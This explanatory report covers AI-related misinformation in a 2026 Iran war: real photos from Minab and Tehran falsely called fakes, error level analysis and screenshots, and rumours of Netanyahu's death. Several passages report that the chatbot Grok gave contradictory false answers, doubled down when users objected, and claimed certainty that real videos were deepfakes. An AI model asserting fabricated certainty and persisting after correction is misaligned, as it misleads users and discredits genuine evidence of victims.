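### The video that was supposed to be from Peshawar

A viral post on X similarly claimed that a video of crowds in front of the ruined school came from Peshawar in Pakistan, where the Taliban attacked a school in 2014. In *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026), DW judged the video authentic and noted that footage from Peshawar looks entirely different. DW also found that Grok had wrongly linked the video to Peshawar.

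*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) documents three incompatible answers that Grok gave about the video. In one answer, it said the video showed Peshawar and linked to an old NBC report as proof, although nothing in the report resembled the clip. When a user objected, Grok replied that the two matched exactly, down to a silver car. It told other users that the video showed Kabul in 2021, and later users that it showed Minab, which was correct. Around the same time, the reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building to a location in Minab and published its coordinates. Airwars gives the same coordinates.

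The mistake cast suspicion on several news organisations besides the Spanish broadcaster RTVE. Grok mislabelled a genuine video from the Spanish news agency EFE as old footage from Kabul. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reported that the correction didn't go viral and that a complaint by EFE's journalists drew many insults. In Germany, the fact-checkers at Correctiv (2026) rejected a claim that the broadcaster ZDF had used images of the Peshawar attack to illustrate Minab.

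Other evidence from the school was harder to dismiss. BBC Verify geolocated a widely shared video in which rescuers find a child's severed arm under the rubble. It also identified at least five buildings with craters and scorch marks in satellite images from 4 March.

### The fakes about the same school

On 27 February, before the Minab strike, an AI-generated image circulated that supposedly showed military equipment inside Karimian Elementary School in Isfahan. The Atlantic reported in March that the image had a visible Google Gemini watermark, and that the school had responded that such equipment couldn't fit on its premises. The magazine argues that the fake "primed" audiences to see the Minab school as a legitimate target.

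That is possible, but the magazine bases its argument on timing, not on any test of what viewers believed. The Minab school also stood beside a real Revolutionary Guard base, so people had another reason to think of it as a target. They could think the strike was justified without doubting the photographs of its victims.

Fakes made by people who wanted to publicise the deaths probably did more to discredit the real pictures. According to Eikdar, the news agencies Fars and Tasnim, both close to the Revolutionary Guards, used AI-generated images on the first day, when only one picture of a dead child had come out. The most prominent image of the strike that day was a picture of a bloody schoolbag. The EBU reported that Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of such a bag, in which Google's SynthID detector found the company's watermark. BBC Verify describes real footage of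 bloodied backpacks in the debris, so there was no need to invent one.

On 3 March, while the real photographs of the graves were spreading, a picture of mourners bent over rows of shrouded bodies appeared on X. Malashenko (2026) quotes a caption mentioning "165 coffins of schoolgirls" in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral*. Two members of the UK parliament shared the picture, Zarah Sultana according to Full Fact and Chris Hazzard according to BOOM. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that it was AI-generated. Several shrouds carried the same portrait, other portraits were smeared and had no features, and some people in the background had impossible limbs. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found said it had shared the image "symbolically", to convey the scale of the tragedy.

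Fake images continued to appear after the burials. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* covers an invented picture of a tribute to the Minab girls. Iran's national team really had posed with school bags in the girls' memory in March, and photographs of that exist.

### How exposing a fake can discredit a real picture

A fact-checker's verdict applies to one file, but a viewer who saw the shrouded bodies and later learned that they were AI-made may remember only that "the picture of the Minab burials" was fake. That description also fits the real photograph of the graves, so anyone who wants to dismiss the photograph can point to a correct fact-check of a different image. Full Fact partly guarded against this by noting that the strike had reportedly happened and that Iranian state media's images of the graves didn't match the fake.

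Alimardani told PolitiFact that the Iranian government had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery", and that identifying those fakes now helped people who denied the bombing. This is plausible, though Alimardani doesn't say how many people came to deny the bombing after seeing an image debunked.

On 9 March, the Tehran Times published photographs of what it called fragments of the missile that hit the school. The newspaper's altered satellite image of a US base likewise gave people a reason to dismiss them. Hany Farid examined the photographs for Reuters and found no sign of manipulation or AI, and two of the parts match known pieces of other Tomahawks. But Reuters couldn't confirm that the fragments were found at the school, so the caption may be wrong even if the photographs are real.

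### The bereaved families

Alimardani and Rigot argue that the victims had to prove their deaths and grief were real. They don't name a Minab parent who had to answer accusers online, as Saeed Ismail did in Gaza, and few parents could have done so during the blackout. Journalists and fact-checkers abroad did most of the work of proving the photographs authentic. But the accusers were in effect also dismissing the accounts of the families, who had already been through a grim process of identification.

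Hassan Salari, who lost his wife and two children, told an Iranian news site that he had recognised his son by a hand resting on a pencil case. He identified his wife by her wedding ring and his daughter by her bracelet and pink bag. Other parents recognised a child by the socks. The only traces searchers found of seven-year-old Makan Nasiri were a blue sweater and a shoe. Six months after the strike, Masoumeh Zakeri told AFP about the last night with her nine-year-old daughter, Motahreh, who had talked about holidays, weddings and the clothes she wanted to buy (*Iranian parents still gripped by grief, six months after school strike*, 2026).

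Airwars used relatives' interviews like these, along with dozens of other sources, to group siblings and parents and establish the children's ages. It adds names from a government list to its minimum toll only after corroborating them elsewhere. It found independent sources for 152 of the 156 people on the prosecutor's list.

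## How were technical-looking analyses used to discredit real photographs?

The people who called the Minab graves fake mostly based their claim on how the photograph looked. In the same weeks, others tried to discredit real photographs from Tehran using coloured maps and chatbot output that resembled laboratory results. Craig Silverman, a journalist who investigates online deception, calls this "forensic cosplay", meaning technical-looking analysis that proves nothing but lends authority to a claim.

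### Heatmaps and the Niloofar Square photographs

At about 9 p.m. on 1 March, an air strike destroyed a police station at Niloofar Square in Tehran while the cafés and shops around it were open. Amnesty International's *Deadly US-Israeli strikes on densely populated Tehran neighbourhoods must be independently investigated* (2026) reports that the strike killed at least 20 civilians. Erfan Kouchari photographed victims there for the Student News Network, a state-affiliated Iranian outlet. The Parspix/Abaca photo service distributed the pictures, and newspapers including The Telegraph and The Guardian published them.

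An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist called the photographs "very likely all AI-generated images". The user's evidence was what looked like heatmaps laid over the pictures, along with output from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT. Kouchari was already defending the photographs on 2 March, so the accusation must have appeared within about a day of the strike. Tech Policy Press reports that people shared the heatmaps widely and cited them as proof, but gives no count.

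A heatmap is a picture in which colour stands for a number, as on a weather map. In image forensics, a program might score each small patch of a photograph for some irregularity and colour the high-scoring patches red. A real heatmap therefore comes from a grid of numbers, and anyone with the same program and file can reproduce it.

Two specialists who examined the Niloofar heatmaps for Tech Policy Press rejected them. Nikos Sarris, a senior researcher at the media verification group MeVer, found that the colours didn't pick out any meaningful fault in the pictures. He added that programs for detecting AI images usually judge a picture as a whole, and that maps of suspicious patches are more suited to an older kind of forgery, in which someone uses Photoshop to paint over part of a real photograph. İlke Demir, who runs Cauth AI, which works on tracing where content comes from, thought that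 AI had generated the heatmaps themselves. Demir pointed to the legend, which read "Low / High / Map", even though "map" isn't a value on a scale.

Sarris's point about whole pictures does not apply to every detector, because some produce local maps. The legend is better evidence that the heatmaps were fabricated, because image generators make that sort of mistake when they imitate diagrams. Neither specialist could say for certain how the user made the heatmaps. But even if they came from real software, coloured patches that correspond to nothing in the picture are not evidence that the picture was AI-generated.

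Kouchari answered on Instagram with pairs of pictures labelled "Original" and "Edited". Both versions showed the same young man, elderly man and girl in pyjamas, in the same positions. The originals were flat and naturally lit, while the edited versions were heavily processed. In the caption, Kouchari predicted that even the raw photographs would not persuade people who wanted to blame AI. The post got 615 likes before Kouchari deleted it.

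The pairs plausibly explain why the published pictures looked odd. Strong editing can give skin and dust an artificial sheen, and some photo filters now include AI tools that may trigger a detector. Here the editing changed the light but not the positions of the people. A determined sceptic could still claim that Kouchari had made the "original" from the edited version, since both reached viewers as Instagram pictures. A file straight from the camera would have been harder to dismiss.

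Another photographer, Hamid Vakili, recorded the same scene seconds later from a different position, and Vakili's pictures show other victims. This is much stronger evidence than Kouchari's pairs because separate views are harder to fake consistently, as with the pictures of the Minab graves. Ordinary viewers can also look for a second angle. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) suggests asking whether only one view exists of an event that many people must have seen.

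Tech Policy Press calls Vakili's pictures independent corroboration, which slightly overstates their independence. Vakili worked for the same photo service as Kouchari, and Abaca also distributed the AI fakes from SalamPix. Nothing connects either photographer to those fakes, but someone who distrusted the supplier would have distrusted both photographers' pictures.

Other evidence didn't depend on the supplier. On 2 March, AFP photographed burnt-out cars and firefighters on the rubble of homes near the square, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published the pictures. In findings published six months later, Amnesty International verified videos of the collapsed police station and of damage up to about 100 metres away. One shows a restaurant with blood on its walls and seats, where the owner says two people died. Satellite images show the station standing on 1 March and destroyed by 6 March.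 Amnesty also interviewed a journalist who went to the square shortly after the attack and estimated that 15 to 20 apartment blocks were uninhabitable. None of this evidence identifies the three people in Kouchari's pictures, but it rules out the idea that AI had invented the attack.

### The crowd in Enghelab Square

On 9 March, The New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square celebrating the choice of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. The same day, an X account called the "Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute" (ERFI) posted a thread describing the picture as "manufactured" and "fabricated".

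TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* lists the signs of manipulation that ERFI said it had found: a uniform noise texture in the crowd, an unusually clean area around the fountain, and flags so evenly spread that ERFI suspected copying and pasting. Screenshots from image forensics software accompanied these claims. The first post drew over 600,000 views, and the screenshots spread to Instagram and other platforms popular with Iranians abroad.

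Well-known accounts repeated the accusation, including those of the American broadcaster Mark Levin, Sana Ebrahimi and Eyal Yakoby, the pro-Israel commentator who in April would post the AI image of bloody streets in Tehran. They accused the newspaper of making propaganda for the Iranian government. Some accounts also said the photograph was from 2020, which would mean it was real but misdated.

On 11 March the newspaper's spokesperson, Nicole Taylor, replied that Khamooshi had taken the photograph on 9 March and that it was "a genuine image". She called ERFI's analysis "fundamentally flawed" because ERFI had examined a reposted copy and mistaken the ordinary effects of compression for tampering. ERFI then deleted the posts that called the picture manufactured or fabricated, and suggested it had only meant to remind the media to verify images.

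The reply was right about the analysis, as the next two sections explain, but a bad accusation doesn't prove a picture authentic. The evidence for Khamooshi's photograph is that it comes from a named photographer and a newspaper that would suffer badly for lying. Tuquero also called it authentic because a photojournalist took it, but didn't describe a separate test. Releasing the original file would have let outsiders check the photograph, but neither TheWrap nor Silverman mentions that the newspaper did so.

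### How error level analysis works

One of ERFI's exhibits was an error level analysis (ELA), a test that looks for edited areas in a JPEG image by re-saving it and mapping how much each part changes when it is compressed again.

JPEG software first separates brightness from colour, and often stores the colour at lower resolution because the eye is less sensitive to it. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from plain grey to a fine checkerboard. It rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a set step, and no program can recover exactly what this rounding removes. The steps are larger for fine patterns than for broad ones, so much of the fine detail rounds to zero and takes up almost no space. A lower quality setting uses larger steps.

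Error level analysis (ELA) relies on the fact that rounding an already round number changes nothing. An analyst saves the suspect picture again at a chosen quality, subtracts the new version from the old one pixel by pixel, and multiplies the differences until they are visible. Parts that have already gone through similar rounding change little and stay dark. An object pasted in from another file may change more and look brighter.

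This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler version of JPEG that handles two neighbouring pixels at a time. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. The software stores the pair's average brightness, rounded to a multiple of 4, and each pixel's distance from that average, rounded to a multiple of 10.

Suppose a camera measures two pixels as 143 and 120. Their average is 131.5, which rounds to 132, and each pixel's distance from the average is 11.5, which rounds to 10. The saved pixels are therefore 142 and 122. Saving them again the same way doesn't change them, because 132 and 10 are already multiples of the two rounding steps.

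Now a forger pastes in an object with pixels of 157 and 125 and saves the picture at the highest quality, which leaves every value as it was. An analyst re-saves it with the camera's steps. The pasted pair has an average of 141, and each pixel is 16 away from it. These round to 140 and 20, so the pixels become 160 and 120, changes of 3 and 5. The untouched pair hasn't changed. When the analyst multiplies the differences by 20, the pasted object shows up as grey on black.

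Real results are never this clean. The analyst seldom knows the camera's processing steps, and sharp edges and busy textures change more than smooth surfaces even in an authentic photograph. A careful analyst therefore compares similar areas, such as two faces or two edges, and asks why one differs from the other. Resizing, sharpening or heavy toning can also cause such a difference, so a bright patch justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the photograph is fake.

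The signs ERFI cited therefore look weak. A distant crowd is a dense mass of heads and flags, so its texture should be similar throughout. Water and bare paving have little fine detail, and compression removes most of it, so a clean area around a fountain is probably normal. Evenly spread flags aren't evidence of copying either. Copying leaves patches that match closely, as in the best-known case from Beirut in 2006, when the photographer Adnan Hajj cloned smoke to make it look heavier. According to Kaptur, Reuters withdrew all 920 of Hajj's photographs. To show copying in Enghelab Square, ERFI would have needed to point to particular flags or faces that recur.

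ELA can sometimes detect an object added to a photograph, but it is less suited to pictures generated entirely by AI. If such a picture has been saved only once, every part has the same compression history, so there may be no inconsistency to find. Even a well-conducted ELA would therefore have been poor evidence that AI had made the crowd.

### Why a screenshot ruins the test

ERFI had run at least some of its tests on screenshots of the newspaper's Instagram post. *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026), published in their newsletter, Indicator, reproduced some of ERFI's exhibits, which show this mistake. In the item, Silverman wrote that a copy downloaded from social media is already a poor test image, and that a screenshot that includes parts of the app around it is "basically useless".

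Before a photograph appears in such a screenshot, Instagram compresses the uploaded file and may shrink it. The phone or computer then scales the picture to fit the screen, which blends neighbouring pixels, and the screenshot records the result. The old 8-by-8 blocks no longer line up with the blocks that ELA creates when it re-saves the image. The screenshot also contains letters and icons whose very sharp edges light up strongly in an ELA map, although they are not part of the photograph.

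Suppose that scaling mixes the brightness of the invented pixels, so that each keeps four fifths of its own and gains a fifth of its neighbour's. The untouched pair becomes 138 and 126, and the pasted pair becomes 151 and 131. The analyst then re-saves the screenshot with the same steps as before.

| | Untouched pair | Pasted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Edited file | 142, 122 | 157, 125 |
| After re-saving | 142, 122 | 160, 120 |
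| Difference × 20 | 0, 0 | 60, 100 |
| Screenshot of the file | 138, 126 | 151, 131 |
| After re-saving | 142, 122 | 150, 130 |
| Difference × 20 | 80, 80 | 20, 20 |

In the screenshot's map, the untouched pixels are four times as bright as the pasted ones, so an analyst who trusted the map would conclude that the wrong part of the picture had been edited. Other starting values would give different patterns. After the mixing, the result depends mostly on where the blended values fall between the rounding steps, and no longer on which pixels were edited. For the same reason, a dark and even map from a screenshot wouldn't have shown that the photograph was unedited.

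### The normal map

ERFI also posted a "normal map" of the same screenshot as decisive evidence. In 3D graphics, a normal map records which way each point of a surface faces. A game can use one to make a flat wall look like rough brick when lit. The map stores each direction as a colour, with red for left-right tilt, green for up-down tilt, and blue for how directly the point faces the viewer. A point that faces straight out has medium red and green and full blue (about 128, 128 and 255), so these maps are mostly pale violet-blue.

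A photograph doesn't record which way each surface faces, so software that makes a normal map from one has to substitute brightness for height. It typically treats bright pixels as high and dark pixels as low, then calculates the slope between neighbours. Neighbouring pixels with values of 142 and 122 produce a gentle slope, while the edge of a white flag against a black coat produces a steep one. The calculation is the same whether the pixels came from a camera, a painter or an image generator.

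A normal map can look alarming because it turns a crowd into coloured ridges, but it contains only the contrasts already visible in the photograph. To use it to detect AI images, someone would first have to find a difference between the slopes in real and AI pictures, then test whether that difference held in new images. Tech Policy Press applies Silverman's phrase to the normal map in particular. The phrase fits the normal map, which isn't a forensic test, better than it fits the ELA, which is a real test that ERFI used on the wrong file.

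### What a sound examination needs

A forensic examiner would start by asking the newspaper or the photographer for the original file, ideally the raw data from the camera. An original usually records the camera model, the time and the JPEG compression settings. A forger can change these details, so an examiner weighs them against other evidence. Tiny faults in a camera's sensor also leave a faint pattern, which an examiner can compare with other pictures from the same camera. Without the original, an honest analyst of the Enghelab Square picture could have said only that the copy was too poor to judge.

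The examiner also needs a validated method, one that other people have tested on many images of known origin, including some that resemble the disputed one. A detector that works well on untouched photographs may do badly on pictures as heavily processed as Kouchari's.

Finally, the examiner needs to know how often the method is wrong, above all how often it flags real photographs. This matters even more when someone runs a picture through several tools. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of ten unrelated tests wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. The chance that a real photograph passes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About 40% of real photographs would therefore fail at least one test, and an accuser could post a failed result and leave out the rest. Nobody has reported how many tools ERFI tried.

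ERFI could have checked its method in a few minutes by running the same tests on a screenshot of an Instagram post whose photograph nobody disputed. If that screenshot had produced similar bright patches, the patches in the Times photograph would not have been evidence that it was fake.

In the SalamPix affair, by contrast, the suspicion was justified. According to Kaptur, the Dutch agency ANP checked the files' metadata, ran forensic tests and found several signs of trouble before it blocked the supplier. The forensics company that Der Spiegel hired cleared one picture, so its method could give an answer that didn't support the accusation. In *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) circled each fault they found so that readers could zoom in and disagree. They also examined an older SalamPix picture, supposedly of a 2022 protest in Mahabad, in which several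 people have deformed or wooden-looking fingers.

Careful analysis takes longer than making a coloured overlay, which anyone can do in a minute. Tech Policy Press argues that ERFI's thread reached far more people than any correction would, and that many in the diaspora had already accepted its conclusion. The thread's 600,000 views make the claim about reach plausible, but the article gives no figure for the corrections and no data on what viewers believed.

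### What is known about the accusers' motives

No published evidence shows that either accuser knew the photographs were real. The X user behind the Niloofar heatmaps has not been identified. If Demir is right that AI made the heatmaps, the user may have requested fake ones on purpose, or may have asked a chatbot for an analysis and believed the result.

ERFI says one of its founders is a scientist with a PhD, based in Australia. Silverman could find the institute only on X and on a since-deleted Google Sites page, and the listed cofounder didn't reply to a message. The Times accused ERFI of acting "dishonestly", while Silverman and Mantzarlis say it didn't understand its own tools. The screenshots favour Silverman's reading, since a skilled deceiver would be unlikely to have left Instagram's interface visible in the evidence. The deletion of the posts fits both accounts, because an embarrassed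 amateur would delete them and so would a liar who had been caught.

Tech Policy Press calls the attack on the Times photograph "coordinated", but its article presents no messages, shared instructions or suspicious timing. Several prominent accounts repeated the attack within two days, but people who share a political outlook often repeat the same post without arranging to. Silverman mentions another incentive, the attention that a dramatic accusation brings on X. This probably motivated many who shared the thread, though nobody has shown that ERFI made money from it.

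People who sincerely distrusted photographs could make the same accusations without any technical analysis. *When Iran's war images become a battle of belief* (Sinaiee, 2026) describes a dispute in late March over photographs of wounded civilians. Users claimed that the victims were actors in make-up, and their proof was that people in pictures of different strikes looked alike. Iran's wartime rules gave them some reason for suspicion, because critics say that permits to photograph bombed places often go only to photographers the authorities trust. Factnameh reviewed several of the pictures and found no evidence of staging. Israel's foreign ministry had reposted one of them on its Persian-language account and compared it to "Pallywood", a long-standing slur that Palestinians stage their suffering.

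One of the accusers in that dispute insisted that a woman in a widely shared photograph was an actress. The accuser deleted the post and apologised after acquaintances of the woman and her husband said that the strikes had destroyed the couple's home.

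## Why did real videos of Netanyahu fail to end rumours of his death?

The photographers accused of faking pictures in Tehran had few ways to defend themselves, but Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had a government press office and could appear on camera whenever he liked. He appeared in five videos between 12 and 18 March 2026, but people online claimed that he was dead and called each new video AI-generated.

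### How the rumour began

The rumour started before anyone complained about AI. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces it to 9 March, when people shared videos of a burning house and claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother Iddo. AFP found that the videos were unrelated to the family. Snopes traced a related story, about an attack on Netanyahu's own home, to the Iranian news agency Tasnim, which had quoted Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, speaking on the Russian-backed channel RT.

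Coincidences kept the rumour going. Two American envoys cancelled a visit to Israel planned for 10 March. When Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting on 11 March, someone asked why in a post that drew 486,800 views. Then Sky News broadcast an interview in which someone off camera called the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, away to see President Trump. A post that shared the clip with the words "Netanyahu is dead" had nothing to do with AI and reached 8.3 million views, more than any other post about the rumour that Tuquero describes.

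Some people also made fakes to support the rumour. In an AI video of 11 March, a man resembling Netanyahu lies on rubble while two rescue workers merge into one. Two days later, an account called "The Kremlin" posted a fake screenshot in which Netanyahu's office called his status "unconfirmed".

Viewers had some reason to be suspicious. Lubell and Elwelly (2026), in *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, reported that journalists had little or no access to Netanyahu's wartime visits and that his office distributed the videos. The EBU also described a 72-second clip on his official account in which he seems to address Iranians in Farsi, which he doesn't speak. The picture was real but the voice was AI-generated, so anyone who suspected his office of using AI was right about at least one video. However, the same clip shows that a living prime minister's office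 may use AI, and even a proven fake would therefore have been weak evidence that he was dead.

The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms from 9 to 17 March, according to a monitoring tool that Tuquero used. That total presumably includes mentions by people who were denying or mocking the claim.

### The sixth finger

On 12 March Netanyahu held his first press conference of the war, by video link. The same day, an X user posted a frame in which his right hand seems to have six fingers, and asked whether he was "no more". *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reported that the post drew nearly five million views.

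Sarah Thompson examined the full recording for Lead Stories in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (2026). At 34 seconds, Netanyahu points with both index fingers, and a shadow briefly forms beside a crease on the edge of his right hand. The frames just before and after it show five fingers. The apparent sixth finger is the natural bulge of the palm below the little finger, as Chowdhury (2026) explains in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*. The shadow made this bulge look separate from the rest of the hand. Poor copies made the illusion stronger, and the viral frame came from a copy with several news channels' logos.

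Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, adds that Netanyahu talked with reporters over the link and that several news organisations covered the event. This is better evidence than the finger count, because a forger would have needed a fake that could answer journalists' questions live. Some doubters pointed to the background instead. Northeast Herald (2026) quotes one who thought a curtain moved in a loop while the flags stayed still. Other people replied that many broadcasts use virtual or static backgrounds.

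### Why extra fingers are now a poor sign of AI

Early image generators often drew too many fingers because they learned from photographs in which fingers bend, overlap and hide one another, and they had no rule for counting them. Chopra notes that this fault has largely disappeared from advanced generators.

A sign of AI is useful only if it appears much more often in fakes than in real footage. Better generators made extra fingers rarer in fakes, but shadows, blur and low-quality copies still make real hands look as if they have an extra finger. People also have more chances to find such a frame in a long video. A ten-minute video at 25 frames a second has 15,000 frames. If an odd shadow created an apparent extra finger in one frame out of 10,000 (an invented rate), someone who checked every frame could expect to find one or two.

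Errors in hands can still reveal a poor fake or a retouched photograph. A sharpened picture of an American pilot in Kuwait, for example, showed four fingers on each hand. That error was in the sharpest copy, whereas Netanyahu's apparent extra finger disappeared in better copies of the video and in the next frames.

### The café, the street and the ambassador

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café in the hills outside Jerusalem. He joked about being dead, using a Hebrew word that also means "crazy about", and held up both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. Showing his fingers answered the accusation, but it couldn't prove the video was real, because a good fake would also have had five fingers on each hand.

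Doubters soon found new faults. The coffee didn't spill and the cup looked full after a large sip. A pocket seemed to jump, someone behind the counter wore a mask, and the date on a screen or receipt supposedly read 2024. *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Tasnim published an article on 16 March calling the video fake, with a screenshot of an AI detector's result. Chopra reports that one detector rated the video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while others disagreed.

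Reuters matched the café's interior with older pictures and confirmed the date from several photos and videos of the visit that the café had posted. Tuquero independently matched beams and shelves with a design company's video from September 2025. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told Nilsson-Julien that the receipt clearly reads 2026 in a better copy. The masks have an ordinary explanation, since Israeli leaders' bodyguards have worn them before to hide their identities. A recording from the pandemic or from 2024 could hardly have included a joke about a rumour from March 2026, unless someone had also faked the sound.

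Forensic tests mostly indicated that the video was real. GetReal Security, which Hany Farid cofounded, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, though they too read the date as 2026. Chowdhury sent the clip to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, and three separate teams of experts judged it very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged pixels around the cup, which the experts attributed to its strong contrast with Netanyahu's jacket.

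The next day Netanyahu posted a video of himself meeting people outdoors. This time viewers noticed that a ring seemed to vanish from his finger. A Community Note, one of the corrections that X users write and rate, cited the ring and called the video fake. Chowdhury plausibly blames compression or a drop in the frame rate, but doesn't report a test.

On 17 March Netanyahu appeared with Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador to Israel, who said that Trump had sent him to make sure the prime minister was all right. Netanyahu replied that he was alive and made another joke about five fingers. Some viewers now claimed that his ears didn't match older pictures. A video released on 18 March from the military command centre in Tel Aviv drew similar complaints about lighting and reflections.

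### Grok's answers

Many people asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the footage was real. On 13 March it generated a reply saying that the press conference frame showed six fingers, "a classic AI artifact". The reply also said that no matching original from the French channel BFM TV could be found, although the Israeli government's press office had put the full recording on YouTube.

Grok also gave the opposite answer about the same hand. Jaano Junction's *Is Netanyahu Dead Or Alive?* quotes, without a date, a Grok reply saying that Netanyahu had five fingers and that the angle created an optical illusion. Grok gave a similar explanation to a user who asked on 15 March.

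That day it also told users that the café video was a deepfake, and in one answer said it was "100% sure" (NDTV, 2026). Its reasons were that nobody had reported such an event and that the post under discussion described the clip as the work of unreleased AI, so it was using the accusation as evidence that the accusation was true.

On 17 March Grok called the Huckabee video "satirical AI-generated content" in one answer and "authentic real-world footage" in another. According to NDTV, Huckabee responded to the first: "I should know. I was there." People who believed the video was real and people who doubted it could each have quoted Grok in support. It is not known how many people changed their minds because of these answers.

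### Why another video added so little evidence

Evidence changes a belief only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. A viewer who thinks the prime minister's office could easily fake any video would expect a new one almost as much if Netanyahu were dead as if he were alive.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It multiplies the odds that Netanyahu is alive, as judged before the evidence, by the chance of seeing the evidence if he is alive divided by the chance of seeing it if he is dead. Suppose a viewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that he is alive, or odds of 1 to 4. Each row starts from that 20%, and all the numbers are invented.

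| New evidence | Chance if alive | Chance if dead | Ratio | Belief that he is alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another official video | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| An allied ambassador's word | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| An independent witness's word | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| A live appearance before rival news organisations | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 96% |

Three more official videos would raise the viewer's belief only to about 23%. Even that estimate is high, because an office that can fake one video can probably fake the next, so the later videos add less than the first. The live appearance counts for far more because it would be very hard to stage if he were dead, although a living prime minister is less likely to risk one in wartime.

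How much a real video persuades viewers depends on how easy they think it is to fake. Hagin argued that if the café video were AI, it would have come from the most advanced model ever made, and that people needed proof that such a model existed. A viewer who accepted this might put the chance of a convincing fake at 10% instead of 90%, and the video alone would raise their belief that Netanyahu was alive to about 70%. The argument was reasonable in March 2026, but it gets weaker as generators improve.

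Some doubters reasoned in a way that no evidence could satisfy. The Tribune's *Israel tries and fails to put Netanyahu death rumours to rest* reports that people asked why Israel would try so hard to dispel the rumours if he were alive. Earlier, others had treated his absence from a meeting as a sign of death. One person can't consistently hold both views, because if his absence makes death more likely, his appearance must make it at least slightly less likely.

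Netanyahu met foreign reporters in person in Jerusalem on 19 March. "I am alive — and you are all witnesses," he told them, according to The Forward's *‘I’m alive!’: Netanyahu speaks in-person amid ongoing online rumors claiming he’s dead*. Most people still saw this on a screen, but competing news organisations had their own footage, so a fake would have required them to cooperate. But Deccan Herald's *'First of all, I just want to say I’m alive'* (2026) reported the next day that the rumours persisted. Someone who believes that journalists would join the plot might put the chance of staging the event at 40%, and would then be only 24% confident that he was alive.

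Chowdhury concludes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. That may describe the replies under his posts, but the replies don't show what the whole audience believed. The Forward notes that much of the attention to the café clip shifted to the smiling barista, which suggests that many viewers accepted the video as real. Viewers who were convinced by the clip had little reason to keep posting about it.

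### Doubts about images of Mojtaba Khamenei

Images of Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, also aroused suspicion, with better reason. In March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify examined a portrait that Iranian media had published widely. He found Google's AI watermark in it and traced it to what appears to be the original, a years-old photograph of Khamenei at a rally. NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports* explains that someone had removed the people around him and changed the background. On 7 April an X account posted a video of him entering a military operations room and attributed it to Iran. Ed Payne's Lead Stories check (2026) found signs of AI in the video and no evidence that any official account had published it.

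Mojtaba Khamenei did not send even a written message to the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*. Some Iranians weren't sure he was alive, according to RFE/RL's *Still No Sign Of Supreme Leader As Iran Kicks Off Funeral Rites*. Later that month, CBC's *Photo of Iran’s supreme leader is AI-edited* (2026) reported that someone had used Google's AI to edit or generate the latest photograph of him in Iranian media.

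On 8 August the Iranian news agency Mehr released a video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei talking with a group of men. Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) notes that Mehr gave no date or place. Salinas's *Iran Releases ‘New’ Video Of Supreme Leader, Immediately Gets Fact-Checked* (2026), in the conservative American site The Daily Wire, reports that an X user linked the video to footage the state broadcaster had posted on 20 March. At the end of August, Reuters still described Khamenei as "entirely unseen and unheard" by Iranians.

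The doubters in these cases were right that the pictures were altered, old or unofficial, so none of the cases is a false AI accusation. Netanyahu's doubters, by contrast, rejected new, genuine recordings that outsiders could check. But the pictures don't show that Khamenei is dead. A wounded leader whose father died in an air strike has good reason to hide, and APA's *Senior Iranian official* (2026) reported in July that he would not appear in public while the conflict continued. His absence is therefore weak evidence of death. The lack of even a dated voice recording is harder to explain, since making one would seem to carry less risk than appearing in public. If Iran released a genuine new video, viewers could reasonably ask for evidence beyond the video itself.

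## What did governments and leaders gain by calling real footage fake?

On 15 March 2026, the day Netanyahu posted his café video, US President Donald Trump accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon", first in a post on Truth Social and then in remarks to reporters on Air Force One. In *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, Cai (2026) compared three of his claims with what Reuters had found. Two were false, and the third was largely right.

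### Trump's claims of 15 March

Trump wrote that Iran had shown phony "Kamikaze Boats" attacking ships and that "these Boats don't exist". Four days earlier, two unmanned boats packed with explosives had rammed the tanker Safesea Vishnu in Iraqi waters, according to its American owner. Aaj TV's *US-owned tanker attacked near Iraq was hit by unmanned boats* (2026) reports that the company based this early assessment on conversations with the surviving crew. Reuters verified that images of two burning tankers came from the shore at Basra. It also examined a video that appeared to show the moment of an attack. Atlas News' *J062-IRAK EXPLOSION PETROLERO* (2026) reports that Reuters recognised the ship and found no older copies of the video, but couldn't independently confirm when it was filmed.

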